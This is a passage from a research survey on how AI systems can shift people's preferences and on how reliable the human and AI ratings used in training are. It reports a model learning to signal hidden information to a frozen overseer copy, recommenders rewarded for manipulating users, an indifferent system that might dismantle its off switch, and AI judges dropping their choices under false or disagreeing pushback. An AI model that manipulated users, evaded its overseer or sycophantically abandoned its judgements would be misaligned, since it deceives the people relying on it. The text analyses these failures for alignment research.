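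How the overseer arrives at the approval score matters. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the problem returned. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on its results. They contrast this with a 2025 proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) by showing raters the simulated consequences of an AI system's advice. Seeing the consequences may help raters notice flattery, but it can also lead them to reward plans that nobody would have approved in advance.

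None of these experiments involved changing a person's preferences. They show that limiting the horizon can stop a system from using an early step to corrupt a later evaluation, which is one way of influencing raters. MONA does not stop a system from flattering someone or framing a choice favourably within a single reply, and the system still has an incentive to make the overseer approve of its current step. MONA may also miss good plans that the overseer cannot understand. The researchers propose it for future systems whose plans people could not reliably check, and do not recommend it for today's systems.

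### Influence without an incentive

A system with nothing to gain from changing people can still change them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found this using path-specific objectives in the news-recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues. Users' interests still drifted, though more slowly than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

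The approach therefore requires people's preferences to be stable, in the sense that actions not aimed at changing them rarely do harm. The 2022 paper compares this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but withstands random fumbling. It suggests that political beliefs may be similar, since people already face influences from many directions. The reporters survey gives some reason for doubt, because a single ordinary question changed many answers. The 2022 paper also mentions a worse possibility, that the content a person finds most interesting also radicalises them, in which case a recommender that only tried to show interesting content would do systematic harm.

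Defenders can reply that deliberate influence is still the greater danger, because a more capable system would be better at finding people's weak points. A system with no incentive to influence people would not look for them, however capable it became. This is a good reason to remove the incentive, but side effects can also grow with capability. In the simulation, accurate recommenders caused faster drift because they showed people the same topics more often. Penalising the changes themselves, as Carroll and colleagues do, addresses both side effects and deliberate influence.

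The incentive can also come from outside the training objective. If a company trained several chatbots with MONA and then chose among them by their long-term ratings, it would again be selecting for steering. MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model that acquired other goals by another route might still pursue them over many steps.

### What people would have wanted otherwise

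Several of these designs need a baseline, an estimate of what people would have wanted without the system's influence. Armstrong and colleagues used the mother's answer, Carroll and colleagues used initial preferences and random recommendations, and path-specific objectives need a default action. Often no baseline is neutral. In the reporters survey, one of the two questions had to come first, and an interviewer who asked only about Communist reporters would still be choosing a frame.

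Baselines are also hard to estimate. Beyond a single time step, designers generally cannot measure the effects that a path-specific objective needs through experiments alone, so they have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. A simpler option is to freeze the reward model before anyone uses the system, though a frozen model would still reward any persuasive wording that annotators had favoured.

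One reply is that an imperfect baseline can still protect people, because a system that cannot affect the baseline cannot exploit mistakes in it by changing what people want. Using two baselines, as Carroll and colleagues do, also reduces the damage if one is badly wrong. Armstrong's compensation scheme needs no such baseline because it uses the scores the system expects with and without a change of values. The reply is reasonable where the main worry is manipulation. But someone still has to choose the baseline, and a recommender that kept everyone near their initial preferences would also hold back people with good reasons to change.

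### Correction while the system runs

Many safety proposals rely on people being able to correct a system after they see how it behaves. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". To make a process uninfluenceable, its designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one.

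The conflict is especially clear with the counterfactual remedy, which sets a system's target as what people would have wanted had they never turned it on. If people use the system for a month, notice an unexpected harm and ask it to change its aims, that target leaves out what they learned from using it. Systems that treat feedback as evidence have a milder version of this problem, because they may wrongly classify a correction as uninformative and ignore it.

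However, correction and indifference are compatible in some designs. The warning concerns systems that count their reward under whichever reward function they end up with. Armstrong's compensated system can change its values by its actions but gains nothing by doing so. The robot that plans as if its reward function will never change also accepts the user's correction. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no reason to interfere, provided that its reward function affects the world only through the robot's own actions. This condition would fail if other people cooperated more with robots that had certain goals, because the robot could then gain by changing its goals.

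Indifference creates its own problems. An indifferent system has no reason to protect the means of correcting it, and might take apart its off switch if it needed the materials. Armstrong also notes that it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain under its present values. For example, a writing assistant that expected its user to start checking figures tomorrow could delete the source data today to save a little time. Designers would have to add separate protections, and each one would give the system some stake in what happens to its values.

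Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it is more important for the system to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An indifferent assistant would help Alice with her diet until she told it to stop, and then order the fast food, because it would have no reason to hold her to her earlier request.

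## Fourth view: influence cannot be avoided, so the objective must say whose preferences count

An indifferent assistant that orders the fast food puts Alice's current preference ahead of her earlier instruction to refuse. On the fourth view, every rule for handling changes of mind, even one meant to be neutral, ranks a person's earlier and later preferences. Designers should therefore choose the ranking openly and build it into the training objective.

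Carroll and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They expect most systems that deal with people to affect what those people want, whether or not anyone intends it. People also use some systems, such as tutoring programs and therapy chatbots, because they hope to change, and a design that ruled out all influence would make those systems pointless.

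### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system observes a state s, such as the conversation so far, and takes an action a. The action leads to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. The reward function R stays the same throughout.

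Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) replaces R with a family of reward functions, Rθ. Here θ (theta) is the person's "cognitive state", which covers everything about them that affects how they evaluate an action. The system's actions can change θ as well as s, according to a transition rule T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a). For example, Alice might be worried about her health in one cognitive state and reassured in another, and an assistant that soothes her moves her from the first to the second.

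Each action now has several ratings, one for each θ. A policy is optimal for a particular θ if it maximises the expected total of Rθ over all H steps, including steps at which the person has a different θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach. In that case designers have to specify which θ to use for evaluating each step before they can call any policy the best.

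Cognitive states include beliefs, moods and appetites because current methods of learning rewards do not separate these from preferences. A person's cognitive state can therefore count as changed when they have eaten breakfast and don't want another, or when they learn that a news story was false. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be odd to call either a change of preference. Designers could treat beliefs as part of the state s, but they would then have to make sure the system gained nothing by deceiving people.

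The paper also assumes that designers know every Rθ and exactly how each action changes θ. Nobody knows this, and the ambiguity would remain even if they did.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he becomes a believer and wants more. If it leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his natural state. He rates each step as follows.

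| Bob's cognitive state | System leaves him alone | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a case that many people would find less troubling, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise.

Suppose the designers add up the ratings Bob gives as he goes along. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because he is still in his natural state when he sees it, and each later one scores +100. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step therefore gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), while leaving him alone gives 10H.

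| Number of steps (H) | Conspiracy theories at every step | Leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Under this objective, influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone once the horizon exceeds two steps. His natural self would rate ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000, but the objective uses that self's rating only once. The case is normatively ambiguous because his influenced self would be just as unhappy about ten steps of being left alone.

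One defence of the result is that Bob ends up more satisfied, as the higher total shows. Carroll and colleagues reply that the total is meaningful only if satisfaction adds up over time and the two Bobs score on the same scale, and philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Another defence is that a natural Bob who truly dreaded this future would have scored the first step far below −100. But if he may lower his score to get his way, his influenced self may raise his own score in response, and the two would keep adjusting their scores forever.

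Adding up ratings can even favor influence that a person opposes both before and after being changed. In another of the paper's examples, a person's original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed self rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both prefer inaction at every step. Over ten steps, inaction yields 50 points, but the system can get 185 by changing the person at once, keeping them changed, and stopping at the last step. The original self would rate that plan at 5, compared with 50 for inaction, and the changed self would rate it at 205, compared with 250. The system gains only because the changed self rates everything higher.

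### Going by the preferences people start with

The obvious remedy is to evaluate every step by Bob's initial preferences, whatever he later comes to want. The system then leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one when the designers learn his preferences. In the second case, if he returned to his natural state by chance, the system would show him more conspiracy theories to change him back, because it still acts on the preferences it learned at the start.

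Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term from debates about whether advanced AI could freeze a whole society's values. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial judgements could likewise keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought the patient would otherwise have come to question. Asking people again from time to time may not help, because after a year of conspiracy theories Bob will probably ask for more.

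An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can still change what that person wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each step at −10. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it even after he stops wanting to be one. His preferences change as a side effect of achieving his original goal.

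However unhappy Derek became, the assistant would make the same choice, because the objective ignores his unhappiness. Few people would want an assistant that could not take their misery into account, though some lifelong ambitions may be worth being miserable for.

### Eight answers to the question

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last in the table, ParetoUD, is their own proposal.

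| Objective | Which preferences judge each step | Intuition | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving people towards preferences that give higher scores |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier self, so winning over the last one is all that matters |
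| Initial | Those the person starts with | A system that ignores later changes should have no reason to cause them | Locks people in, or changes them and leaves them unhappy |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | People should be free to develop in their own way | Cannot aim for anything better than that development, and can still change people |
| Constrained real-time | Those the person has at that step, with every policy that alters their development ruled out | Once influence is impossible, current satisfaction is a safe target | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
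| Myopic | Those the person has now, with only the next step counted | A system that ignores the future cannot exploit it | Some influence takes a single step, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | If we know the right preferences, we should use them | Somebody has to identify them, and serving them can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach, each with a veto | Nobody should be worse off, by any of their own lights, than without the system | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

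Several proposals from the other views fit into this scheme. The path-specific objectives and the penalty on preference shifts resemble the natural-shifts objective. Coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged objective, and so is any attempt to remove a person's biases and serve the preferences that remain.

The objectives lead to different behaviour in the paper's examples. The next table covers Bob, Derek, and a reader who trusts a news service that can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Bob begins in his natural state and Derek with his ambition.

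| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Conspiracy theories | Left alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Conspiracy theories | Pushed into poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Left alone | Left alone | News |
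| Myopic | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Left alone | Left alone | News |

Under the final objective, the assistant stops encouraging Derek at the last step, presumably so that his ambition returns in time for him to look back on the whole period with approval.

Unless designers choose the right preferences to privilege each time, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the outcomes that Carroll and colleagues consider undesirable in all three cases. Both do so by recommending inaction in every case, which means showing ordinary news, because the paper treats that as what the reader would get by default. Carroll and colleagues built these small examples to expose weaknesses, so the examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also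 allow that people may disagree about which outcomes are bad.

### Where ordinary RLHF fits

Most developers never choose among these objectives, but their training methods may determine which one a system optimizes. A recommender trained on clicks over a long period comes closest to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for chatbots to the final objective. An annotator usually reads a whole reply before judging it, so by then it has already affected her, perhaps by flattering her, sounding authoritative or leaving out an awkward fact. If we treat each word as a step, she judges every word in the state of mind she has at the end, which those words helped produce. Similarly, if the system shows Bob a single conspiracy theory and then asks for his verdict, his influenced self gives it +100, while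 his natural self would have given inaction only +10. The final objective therefore rewards influence even when there is only one step.

This interpretation depends on several simplifying assumptions. The system must be able to infer the person's state of mind from what it observes, different people must change in the same ways, and training must cover the situations that arise later. Annotators must also return to the same starting point before they read each reply. Carroll and colleagues concede that applying the idea of preference change to someone reading a few paragraphs is a stretch.

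The match also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole reply, the same training resembles the myopic objective, because developers usually reward one reply at a time. If developers had users rate each message during a conversation and trained for the highest total, the training would be close to the real-time objective. If they learned what a user wanted at the outset and trained on long simulated conversations, it would be close to the initial objective.

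When the simplifications fail, the reward model blends the judgements of many people in many moods. This blend amounts to a privileged objective that nobody chose, and Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect it to strike the right balance. They regard their simplified comparisons as charitable to current practice.

The model also differs from real training in who rates the system. In the model, Bob both rates the system and lives with the results, but paid annotators usually judge conversations written for someone else. RLHF then rewards a system for influencing the annotator. Whether the system also influences users depends on whether the same techniques work on them.

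### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about the real-time objective for cases with two cognitive states, where every action has a predictable effect and a person who has changed cannot change back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average score per step after influencing the person than it can by never influencing them, then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

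This is because the loss from influencing someone happens once, while the gain recurs. If changing someone loses 50 points and then yields half a point more per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 100 steps. Even a slight advantage is enough given enough time. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the same reasoning applies.

Short horizons therefore help against influence that takes many steps to achieve or to raise the score, but the example of the trusting reader shows their limits. Clickbait scores higher than news at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned, and later scores fall. A system that counts only the next step chooses clickbait. One that looks further ahead learns that clickbait loses more later than it gains at first, so it chooses news until the final step. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly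 for this reason.

Lengthening the horizon can also make other kinds of influence worthwhile. A horizon long enough to stop a service from using clickbait might lead it to make its users addicted instead. In one constructed example, a system with a horizon of one step cannot influence the person. With a horizon of two to five steps it can, but it would lose more than it gained. Influence is optimal from six to fifteen steps and stops being optimal at sixteen, because the changed person's scores decline over time. No single horizon removes every bad incentive, so developers would have to know which kinds of influence a particular system could exert.

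It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. Such a system picks one video at a time, but its predictions depend on what happens afterwards. If the company repeatedly deploys the system, collects new data and retrains it, each version improves on the behaviour of the last. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate predictions this process ends at the same policy as training with a long horizon. They leave open how closely actual recommenders match this result, because real predictions are less accurate and real audiences keep changing.

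### Acting only when every self agrees

With ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues try to allow good influence without having to define it. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Write EUθ(π) for the total score that a policy π would be expected to earn if the person in state θ judged every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach

The system then chooses a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy scores at least as well for every θ and better for at least one. Each self compares policies only by its own scores, so the method doesn't depend on whether one Bob's 100 points equal another's, and it therefore avoids the outbidding problem.

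The paper illustrates ParetoUD with Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor would be happy with either career, Taylor as a cook would rather be a cook, and Taylor as a teacher would rather be a teacher, so no choice is best for all three. But all three agree that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets an AI adviser encourage Taylor towards either career, even though this will change what Taylor wants.

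Bob's selves have no such common ground. Every conspiracy theory lowers his natural self's score from +10 under inaction to −100, so that self vetoes any policy that shows him one. His influenced self loses 200 points each time the system leaves him alone, but he can't veto inaction because it is the standard of comparison, so inaction wins by default. ParetoUD therefore permits the fewest policies when a person's selves disagree most, which are the cases the fourth view was meant to resolve. Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rankings had a similar weakness, since they gave the least guidance when framing mattered most.

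Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They reply that when a system cannot do anything that all of a person's selves would welcome, designers should perhaps ask whether to build it. They also note that each of the seven other objectives can produce a system that at least one of those selves would prefer had never existed. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a similar test for governments and companies that steer people's choices, in which the people affected must approve of the steering both before and after it happens.

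ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one unit short of his target. An assistant could make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. His original self, who wanted two, would be fully satisfied, but his new self would score the situation at −5 because he is worried and still misses his target. ParetoUD allows the assistant to influence him in this way, and Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

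The trouble seems to be that each self judges how much water Charlie drinks while taking its own level of anxiety for granted, so no self counts the added anxiety against the plan. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation that a person in their model can rate actions and outcomes in the world but cannot directly object to becoming a different person.

### What counts as doing nothing

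ParetoUD compares every policy with inaction. The natural shifts and constrained objectives also depend on this baseline. So does the paper's definition of influence as any departure from how the person's θ would have developed had the system done nothing.

It is often unclear what doing nothing would mean for a deployed assistant. A chatbot that never replies is hardly a realistic alternative, and a news feed has to show something. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have compared them with chronological feeds, other algorithms, random selection and having no platform at all, but they have not agreed on a single baseline.

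The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Under ParetoUD, the trusting reader gets news because Carroll and colleagues treat news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary, and the disillusioned self prefers news and vetoes any switch to clickbait. If the service had always shown clickbait and we took that as the baseline instead, the trusting self would veto a switch to news because it gives clickbait higher scores, and the reader would keep getting clickbait.

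Alice's assistant faces the same difficulty. If she would phone the restaurant herself were the assistant to do nothing, then ordering for her changes little, and the Alice who asked for help with her diet has hardly any grounds for a veto. If she would instead give up and eat what is in the fridge, the order clearly makes her diet worse, and the earlier Alice would veto it. The longer she relies on the assistant, the harder it becomes to tell which she would have done.

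Carroll and colleagues reply that a baseline is still useful for analysing a system in theory, and that developers have more reason to be careful about influence when the baseline is hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it does not specify which baseline a developer should use.

### Which selves deserve a say

ParetoUD gives a veto to every self that the person could become under some policy, including selves that only deception or relentless pressure could produce. A system with more power to manipulate people may therefore do less for them. Suppose an assistant could recommend a reliable newspaper to Bob. His natural self would welcome the recommendation, but the conspiracy theorist he might become would hate it. If the assistant cannot turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that self has no veto and the recommendation is allowed. If a more capable version of the assistant could do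 so, ParetoUD rules out the recommendation, even if the assistant would never use this ability.

Excluding selves that exist only because of manipulation would solve this, but someone would then have to decide which changes count as manipulation, which ParetoUD was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule also leaves out selves whose preferences might deserve to count, such as a wiser or better-informed Bob whom no policy could produce.

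An alternative is to give each self a weight instead of a veto. Pettigrew has developed such a theory for people who face decisions that will change them. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant step forward but find it unclear how to choose the weights, and they warn that reassessing the weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans. In a preliminary attempt, they also treated a person's selves like voters and combined their scores with standard formulas for group welfare. These formulas did not seem to produce better influence than the eight objectives.

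A paper posted on an online forum, *static vs dynamic alignment*, favours the simpler answer of going by what the person wants now. The paper calls an AI system statically aligned if it pursues what the person wanted at the time of training, and dynamically aligned if its aims change to match what the person currently wants. Its author thinks that training is more likely to produce static alignment but that dynamic alignment would be better.

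Carroll and colleagues analyse a similar rule, in which the system makes a new plan at every step and judges the whole plan by the person's preferences at that moment. The system has no reason to turn a natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and if he changes his mind unaided, it adapts to his new preferences. But it keeps showing conspiracy theories to an influenced Bob. It also pushes Derek into poetry and stops as soon as he is unhappy. If his old ambition returned, it would start again.

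Kanwal and Tran argued in 2026 that if preferences have several layers, designers must decide which layer has authority as well as which moment. A snapshot of what someone wants today may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Kanwal and Tran also argued that satisfying expressed preferences cannot be the whole of alignment, because by that measure a system that respects people looks the same as one that gains their agreement by shaping what they want.

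Layers help with Alice because her craving for fast food is passing and her concern for her health is lasting. An assistant that prioritized lasting commitments would have a reason to hold her to her first request. Layers help less with Bob, because becoming a conspiracy theorist may change his goals and his sense of who he is, as well as his taste in videos.

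## How far wording and presentation move the ratings that train models

The more often wording and presentation change the answers collected for training, the more it matters which self or frame developers trust. If people who compare chatbot replies answer much more consistently than participants in the classic experiments did, the four views disagree about a problem that rarely affects training.

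### The sceptic's case

In many annotation tasks one reply is clearly better, and no ordinary change of wording will make people prefer the worse one. Comparisons also cancel some effects of wording. If strict instructions lower everyone's opinion of both replies by 10 points, the gap between them stays the same, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap.

Careless errors tend to cancel out in large samples. Where errors are biased in one direction, developers can add terms to the model for particular annotators or items. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as the strongest defence of current practice and accept that such models are available. They reply that developers should discard answers that reflect no preference but learn what they can from answers that depend on the wording, and that a single noise model treats both as the same kind of error.

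Some recent evidence favours the sceptic. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants said how important various qualities of AI replies were to them, then talked to chatbots and rated the replies. The survey listed the qualities in random order, so Chen and colleagues could test for an order effect like the one in the reporters survey. A quality's position changed its average importance rating by at most 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect was not statistically significant. However, a list of qualities that most people want is less prone to order effects than two questions that invite conflicting answers.

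### Asking the same annotator again

To see how consistent annotators are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. To find similar items, they used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how close the lists were. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

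The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by 90 to 100 people, and in four of those pairs one request is worse than the other. In one pair, for example, the worse request asks for a more graphic account of children hurting a cat. A careful annotator should report such a difference, yet about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies (44 percent) are cases where an annotator scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, according to the coding in the paper's appendix.

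The other three pairs ask for much the same thing in different words, which makes them a better test of framing.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts about Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

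Across these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of the 281 comparisons and by no more than 15 points in 70.8 percent. Many people scored the two wordings of the app requests very differently, but the averages barely moved, which supports the sceptic. For the reactor requests, one person gave the first wording 100 and the second 0, and the average fell by 15 points. That result does not support the sceptic, because more annotators would only have measured the fall more precisely.

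The two reactor requests may not be equivalent. One involves ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, and a person could reasonably consider one more dangerous. A single researcher decided which pairs matched. The evidence that rewording shifts a whole group's ratings therefore rests mostly on one pair. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, one of two reworded pairs produced a statistically significant shift.

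The PRISM figure has different problems. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical replies, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. These 44 cases show instability over time, not an effect of wording, because the text stayed the same. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand and judged that 25 had no real preference behind them, 14 reflected preferences constructed on the spot, four came from misreading or confusion, and one reflected a real but unsettled view. In one of the four cases of misreading or confusion, someone gave 47 to a chatbot that had merely repeated the user's words. All 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges ended up in the no-preference group, but the type of content was one of the sorting criteria. A simpler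 possibility is that a greeting's score depended on which other greetings it appeared with, since PRISM participants rated up to four replies to the same opening prompt.

An appendix reports a much higher rate of inconsistency for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs, without explaining the difference. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, each with up to four opening replies and so up to six pairs. The larger pool may therefore consist mostly of different replies to the same prompt, which people ought to rate differently. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of similar pairs, but this is close enough to 54.9 percent that it may come from the same pool. The 19.9 percent is therefore the safer figure.

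### When unstable scores change a verdict

A person's scores can change without changing which reply ranks first. Chen and colleagues found that the typical gap between a participant's highest and lowest scores in the opening round was 52 points, so a shift of 15 would rarely make the worst reply beat the best. But if four replies were spread evenly over that range, neighbouring replies would be only about 17 points apart, and modest shifts in both scores could reverse their order.

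This is one reason to collect rankings or comparisons, which discard differences in how people use a scale. Chen and colleagues found some support for this when they predicted participants' ratings in one conversation from their other conversations. Estimates of how much each person valued particular features helped predict the level of their scores, but did not detectably help predict the order of the replies. Developers still cannot assume that ratings and comparisons are interchangeable, since Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers ranked the same bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them.

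Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority view on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's scores. This does not measure whether people give the same item different scores. Someone with firm views could still vary a lot within the privacy theme, because it contains both mild and serious requests.

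They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, counting a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not show how it gets 18.6 percent from these counts. If it adds them, there were about 150 prompts, and dropping the less consistent half changed the verdict on only about 11 percent of them.

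The more consistent half also scored requests 13.2 points higher for harm on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors tend towards leniency and so do not cancel out. Alternatively, strict people may look more consistent because many of their scores are near the top of the scale. The data do not show that the stricter scores are more accurate. A developer who filtered for consistency would therefore also choose a stricter standard of harm, perhaps without noticing.

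### What people know about their own choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well annotators keep track of what they chose. The method comes from experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. In the best-known version, psychologists secretly swapped photographs of faces that people had just picked. Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. After half of the choices, Wu showed them the reply they had selected on a new page and asked why it was better. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected reply instead and told them they had selected it.

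Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 participants never pointed out any. One participant had picked a reply that explained Lucifer's name "morning star" by referring to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in a reply that called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The reasons people wrote suggest that fewer of them accepted the substituted reply than the headline figure implies. In 42 cases (21 percent), the reason matched the substituted reply, so the person seems to have accepted it. In another 69 (34.5 percent), the reason matched the reply the person had originally picked, even though they had not reported a swap. The remaining 71 reasons were too vague to match either reply. Wu used language models to classify the reasons and then checked the results by hand.

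The 91 percent of swaps that went unreported is evidence of weak self-knowledge. It does not estimate how many training labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation platforms record the click unchanged, and someone who cannot remember it a moment later may still have clicked on the better reply. Asking annotators to explain their choices is still a poor check on the labels, because people can write a sensible explanation for a choice they never made. The study's page also showed only one reply, whereas professional platforms often keep both in view, which might make a swap easier to notice.

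Participants in Wu's study agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1 percent of pairs, when guessing would give 50. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators about 63 percent of the time. These figures measure disagreement between people, so they do not show that any individual would change their answer, but they suggest that many of these pairs were far from clear-cut.

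People may also reward things they never mention when asked what they want. Chen and colleagues compared PRISM replies to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote them and where they appeared on the screen. A reply one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.6 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings raised the score by 1.9 points, while the same increase in refusals or disclaimers lowered it by 2.1. The survey of priorities did not cover any of these features.

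Participants' stated preferences still helped predict their ratings. Those who prioritised a quality gave better ratings to models that other participants had found strong on it. But they did not clearly favour replies that scored higher on a text measure of that quality, such as a count of cautious phrases for safety. Participants seem to have been describing their impressions, which are associated with concrete features of the replies. For example, they found longer replies more factual, so someone who asks for facts may end up rewarding length.

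Chen and colleagues did not vary length while holding content fixed, and longer replies may contain more useful information, so the 5.6 points do not measure presentation alone. More specific questions might help developers separate the effect of length from that of content. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings, but their general priorities did not predict how much weight they gave it.

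### AI judges as substitutes

A developer who distrusts human annotators can have a language model compare the replies instead, as Constitutional AI does. Wu tested fifteen models as judges on 200 pairs of replies from the same dataset. Each model picked a reply and gave its reasons. In one test, Wu then calmly and falsely told the model that it had picked the other reply. In another, Wu named the model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider.

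Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six did so 4.1 to 33 percent of the time. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons in the first round, acceptance rose significantly in four models. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, which suggests that this model had been catching the error by checking its earlier explanation. Six models still caught nearly every false statement without reasons to check.

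Models gave in far more often when someone disagreed with their choice than when someone misstated what they had chosen. The median rate of giving in to disagreement was 91.4 percent across thirteen models, excluding two for which a coding error had mixed the two tests. Models that had firmly corrected a false statement about their choice usually dropped that choice when someone disagreed with it.

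An ordinary pipeline queries an AI judge once and nobody disputes its answer, so these figures are not a rate of wrong labels either. They matter more where a judge reads text that could contain such pressure, including the replies it is judging. Wu also found that models accepted the false statement more often on pairs where their first choice had differed from the human label. In those cases, accepting it made the judge agree with the human annotators, so the label may not have become worse.

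According to research that Chen and colleagues review, AI judges also favour longer replies, as people do. Replacing people with AI judges would therefore not remove the effects of presentation, but it would make some of them easier to measure, because a developer can show a model the same pair in several wordings and orders. Many of Wu's fifteen judges were small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and stronger ones may change their choices less often.

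### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu next tested how much wrong labels harm reward models. Before training, Wu reversed a random share of the labels on the 160,800 training comparisons and left the 8,552 test comparisons unchanged. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred reply higher, and the reward margin is the average amount by which that reply's score exceeds the other's. The table shows Wu's accuracy results for the smaller of two reward models beside a worked example in which 75 percent of people really prefer A to B.

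| Labels reversed at random | Wu: loss of accuracy | Example: recorded share choosing A | Example: fitted gap rA − rB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 65% | 0.62 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 50% | 0 |

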